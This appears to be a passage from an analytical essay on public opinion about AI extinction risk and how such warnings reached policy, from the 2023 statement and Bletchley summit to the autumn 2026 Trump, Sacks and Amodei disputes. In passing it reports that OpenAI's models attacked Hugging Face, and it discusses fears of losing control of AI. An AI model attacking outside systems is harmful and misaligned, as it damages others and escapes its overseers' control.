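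The eight-in-ten figure also doesn't show that anyone puts AI first. About as many people called protecting workers important, and most said the same of limiting environmental damage and growing the economy. They could call everything important because they never had to choose. When the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Yet around 60 percent of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. For many people, AI seems to matter most as a cause of problems they already have. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his greatest concern about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

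In an experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 14,239 people in seven countries had to choose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. They chose proposals that put safety ahead of innovation more often than the reverse, by 12 percentage points, and those who saw AI as risky preferred safety most strongly. This shows that people will give up some innovation for safety, but because the proposals were about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, it doesn't show whether they would do so to prevent extinction.

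In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) also found, in an older survey from 2023, that Americans who perceived more risk from AI were more likely to support slowing it down or banning some systems. Neither study shows that perceiving risk caused the preference, since people might hold both opinions because they dislike technology companies. Consistent with this, people who trusted AI companies were less supportive of restrictions.

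The findings are easier to reconcile if we imagine that one person, a hospital nurse named Dana who has two children, answered all the questions.

| What the question measures | Question | Dana's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | "How likely is it that AI will wipe out humanity?" | "Maybe 5 percent" |
| Worry | "How concerned are you about that?" | "Somewhat" |
| Priority | "What is the most important problem facing the country?" | "The cost of living" |
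| Willingness to act | "Which of these messages would make you contact your representative?" | "The one about chatbots and children" |

These findings are consistent with one another. Quinnipiac would count Dana among the 73 percent who are concerned, and in the message test her answers would help put existential risk last. If she read five headlines about extinction, she might raise her estimate of the risk a little without worrying any less about chatbots. If she heard Soares speak, she might raise it much more and still have everyday concerns such as paying the rent.

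Telling a pollster that you support a policy takes even less effort than making a phone call. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans would rather slow AI down than stop it. A politician who wants to know whether the issue will lose them votes needs to know how many of these people would change their vote over it.

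That number can change suddenly. In a discussion published by The Argument, a magazine that runs its own polls, its director of political data recalled that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, was unpopular long before it happened. Yet the polls gave little sign of how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022. Another participant, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, feared that it would take a crisis to make AI matter as much to voters.

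## How the wording of the risk entered policy

Politicians can react to an extinction warning before voters care about it. On 7 June 2023, eight days after the 22-word statement made headlines, the British government announced that it would host the first global summit on AI safety. The headlines may not have prompted the summit, since the prime minister had discussed "existential threats" with the heads of three AI laboratories six days before the statement came out.

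### How to test for influence

Political scientists who want to explain a single decision reconstruct it step by step, which they call process tracing. For news coverage, this takes four checks:

1. Fix the order of events. Coverage can't have caused a decision that officials had already made. This check can rule out an explanation but can't confirm one, because a great many things happen before any decision.
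2. Look for officials citing the coverage. A minister who mentions "the reports" has at least noticed them. Emails and minutes are better evidence than speeches, since a speechwriter may add a famous warning to a plan that is already finished.
3. Trace borrowed wording. An unusual phrase that turns up first in headlines and then in a speech is a good clue, unless officials had used it before or could easily have got it elsewhere.
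4. Consider other causes, such as lobbying, private briefings, an election, or a real incident that reporters and officials were both reacting to.

It is often hard to separate the influence of news coverage on policy from that of the warnings it reports. An official who quotes the 22-word statement may have read it in a newspaper, on the Center for AI Safety's website or in an adviser's memo. The quotation shows that the statement reached the official, but only suggests that it did so through the news.

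What counts as policy also matters. In a 2006 review of research on the media and politics, Stefaan Walgrave and Peter Van Aelst distinguished symbolic responses, such as speeches, from substantive ones, such as laws and budgets. They thought the media influenced the symbolic kind more easily.

### "Extinction" in 2023

On 24 May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. The government's account of the meeting listed existential threats among the risks they discussed, so Sunak knew of the idea before the statement made headlines. Coverage of the pause letter in March may have helped bring about the meeting, but ChatGPT may also have contributed.

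Just after the statement came out, Sunak said people would be concerned by "the reports that AI poses existential risks", and that he wanted to reassure them that the government was looking at this carefully. His remark shows that the coverage led a prime minister to comment. The only link between the coverage and the summit he announced a week later is timing.

That September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the statement to the European Parliament and then proposed an expert body for AI like the United Nations' climate panel. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) cites her speech as evidence that talk of catastrophe is influencing policy. Sunak also quoted the statement in a speech on 26 October, though he added that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk yet and that some experts thought it would never happen. Both leaders credited the experts,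 so their speeches certainly drew on the statement, but neither credited a news report.

Six days after Sunak's speech, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at the Bletchley Park summit. It does not contain the words "extinction" or "existential". Its strongest phrase is "serious, even catastrophic, harm", which is much weaker than a warning of extinction because a catastrophe can leave most people alive. The signatories included the United States and China, and diplomats probably chose words that every government could accept. A reporter who wrote that 28 countries had warned of human extinction would have been wrong, even though Sunak had quoted such a warning the week before.

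Other wording in the declaration suggests that its drafters were more likely to have got their ideas from expert advice than from newspapers. They wrote about "frontier" AI, which is AI companies' term for their most capable models, and about problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". Neither expression is in the 22-word statement, and "alignment" was uncommon in headlines in 2023, but both were common among AI companies and safety researchers.

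On the day of the signing, Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, used the word "existential" in a different sense. In a speech in London, she described an elderly man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, and asked whether that was not existential for him. His loss isn't existential in the technical sense, but Harris was drawing attention to harms that were already happening by using a word that the extinction warnings had made famous.

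Officials sometimes name an unexpected influence. President Biden signed an executive order on AI two days before the summit, and his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, in which the villain is a rogue AI. Reed said the film had given the president plenty more to worry about. By the second check, the film's link to Biden's worries is better documented than that of most newspaper articles.

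### What academic work can establish

Bareis and colleagues write that the narrative of catastrophic AI is already "materializing in policy decisions", a broader claim than these events support. They give several examples besides von der Leyen's speech. In 2024 the European Commission appointed Yoshua Bengio to chair a group working on its code of practice for general-purpose AI. That year California legislators also considered SB 1047, a bill the Center for AI Safety had helped to draft, which would have required safety tests for advanced models.

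The bill is good evidence of influence through lobbying rather than the news, but the governor vetoed it. Bengio's appointment is weaker evidence, since he is one of the world's most cited computer scientists and the Commission might have wanted him whatever he thought about extinction.

Their remaining example is less convincing now. They argue that Elon Musk's alliance with President Trump, and the ties of the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen to Vice President Vance, brought existential risk to the centre of American policymaking. Musk has feared AI since at least 2014, but Andreessen is well known for opposing such fears, and Trump called them a hoax eight months after the paper came out.

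The method could not have tested these claims in any case. Bareis and colleagues searched two databases of academic literature in September 2024, found 233 publications, and ended up with 81 peer-reviewed papers that dealt mainly with existential risk from AI. Reading these closely can show what academics assume. For example, many define an out-of-control AI as conscious or self-aware, which the usual argument about loss of control does not require. Close reading can't show what a minister read or why a committee changed a sentence. To find that out, a researcher could count mentions of AI and extinction in parliamentary debates each week, check whether they rose before or after news coverage did, and then interview the people who drafted the policies.

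### Washington's responses in autumn 2026

The first response to Jacob Coxon's thread of 8 September has the clearest link to it. Two days later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a defence industry conference that it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop", and described fears that had "coalesced in one well-written tweet". Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), a Bloomberg report, identifies the tweet as Coxon's. News coverage had helped make the post famous, but Michael did not mention that coverage in the quoted remarks.

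Michael had other reasons to dismiss a warning from someone who had worked at Anthropic. He had helped lead the Pentagon's negotiations with the company over limits on military use of its models. After the talks broke down, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a threat to its supply chain, and Anthropic sued.

On 14 September, President Trump wrote that the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" was a hoax. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press story, he was pushing back against Amodei, Altman and Musk, who had called for more government oversight that weekend. His own posts support this, because in them he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that would bankrupt them. His remark therefore has a documented link to the executives' proposals, but only timing connects it to Coxon's thread or the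 coverage of it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said two things had convinced him that AI development should slow down: AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. His title echoes *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had published in July, six weeks before Coxon resigned. Coxon's thread may have affected when Amodei published his essay, which came out four days later, but the idea and the phrase predate the thread.

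The best evidence that the viral warnings reached the White House concerns David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that while the warnings were spreading, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the backlash was a coordinated "psyop" connected to the election season. Sacks also told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Basu thinks Trump added his own grievances to a story his allies were already telling. That is plausible, but the evidence is that Trump and his allies made similar arguments, not that anyone saw Sacks persuade Trump.

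Trump's wording gives little indication of where it came from. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) quotes him as mocking the idea that robots "will be marching into our Cities". Coxon compared AI development to "Terminator" on CBS, but robot armies have been in films for decades, so Trump could have got the image elsewhere.

On 29 September the heads of the AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it included internal and external reviews of the technology. Amodei later wrote that the accord recommended steps similar to his proposal to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. He may overstate his influence, since his company signed the accord, but if he did influence it, his proposal reached policy without any help from reporters.

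Trump announced a federal task force on 4 October. AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) places the announcement after the meeting with the executives and does not mention Coxon. Trump said the task force would "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Its members include Michael and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Again, only timing links the announcement to coverage of extinction. The midterm elections were a month away, and Curi's *Washington's message to AI execs* (2026) later described AI leaders as a political liability in Washington.

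The name of the task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", shows how tracing an idea by its wording can mislead. Coxon had warned that companies were racing to superintelligence. Trump uses nearly the same word as a new brand name for AI, and presents it as something America should be proud to lead. A computer search for borrowed wording would find a match, even though Trump was not repeating Coxon's warning.

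In November, a journalist on CBS's *60 Minutes* asked Trump whether the United States should accept AI's risks to stay ahead of China. Trump said, "I don't mind guardrails," but added that he did not want them to leave America far behind. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) described his answer as a sign of openness. No documented evidence connects the answer to the extinction stories.

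It is also unclear how much Trump had changed his mind. *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits* (Ingham, 2026) reported that on 13 September, the day before the "hoax" posts, he rejected a slowdown but said guardrails could be added. A story that starts with those posts shows him softening, while one that includes his remarks from the day before shows him briefly becoming angrier and then returning to roughly his previous position.

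### How a frame points to a remedy

People who describe AI as an extinction risk usually want to act before anything goes wrong, since there may be no second chance. Pauses and treaties therefore seem like natural responses, especially because the 22-word statement compares the risk with nuclear war. At the end of November, Hassabis endorsed a call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to ensure that humans always control AI. The heads of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI should be allowed to surpass people.

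When people describe the danger as China winning, delay looks like a mistake. Trump wrote that only China was happy about the opposition to AI and data centres. But rivalry can also support policies other than speed. Amodei, who also wants to stop authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, concludes that America should restrict China's access to advanced chips so that America itself can be careful. He also welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

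If the problem is that products hurt customers, the obvious remedies are product rules and lawsuits. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks wants to discipline AI companies through product liability rather than government approval of models. In the European Union, strict liability rules take effect on 9 December. These require injured people to show that a product was defective and harmed them, but not that its maker was careless.

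Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm they would have to pay for. That incentive is much weaker for a disaster that would cost more than the company owns, and absent for extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. Sacks's remedy can therefore seem sufficient to someone who thinks of AI mainly as a consumer product, but it will seem almost irrelevant to anyone who expects a loss of control.

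### Amodei's proposals and Sacks's reply

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a possible law for the most advanced AI. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve an industry's interests instead of the public's. Amodei's and Sacks's descriptions have little in common when compared using Entman's four functions.

| | Amodei | Sacks |
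|---|---|---|
| Problem | People could lose control of AI or use it to do great harm | Small companies could not afford the rules |
| Cause | AI that improves faster than its makers can make it safe | Large companies that want protection from competitors |
| Moral judgment | Building AI too fast is reckless | The large companies are serving themselves |
| Remedy | Risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies, and limits on the speed of development | Product liability |

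Under Amodei's plan, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block dangerous training or releases. He still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

Sacks objects that fixed costs burden small companies more than large ones. Suppose an audit costs $5 million. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01 percent of it on the audit, while a start-up with $5 million would spend everything it had. Sacks said such rules would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use.

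Sacks's objection is strong if the law covers smaller models that anyone can download and alter, and much weaker if it covers only the largest developers. Amodei's outline is for "frontier" AI, which suggests the narrower law. However, VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that safety advocates also worry about the smaller models. Exempting those models would answer Sacks but would not address that danger.

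Other parts of the plan don't look like an attempt at capture. A company that wanted to protect itself would probably ask Congress to override stricter state laws and shield it from lawsuits. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the new law should not protect a company from liability. He and Sacks both support product liability, but Amodei doesn't think it is enough and wants regulation as well.

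Amodei does have something to gain from a coordinated slowdown. In September, when Anthropic was ahead, he wrote that it would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Like Sacks, Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei stands to gain, but he concludes that companies in such a race need regulation, and he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. The sentence "Critics say Amodei's plan serves Anthropic" would be accurate about both men but would omit that Sacks wants fewer rules, while Karpf wants rules that the companies don't control.

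Trump and Sacks, though on the same side, also disagree about the effects of regulation. Trump said strong regulation would bankrupt the AI companies, whereas Sacks said the big laboratories could absorb the costs. VandeHei and Allen noted that there were no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, so neither prediction has been tested yet.
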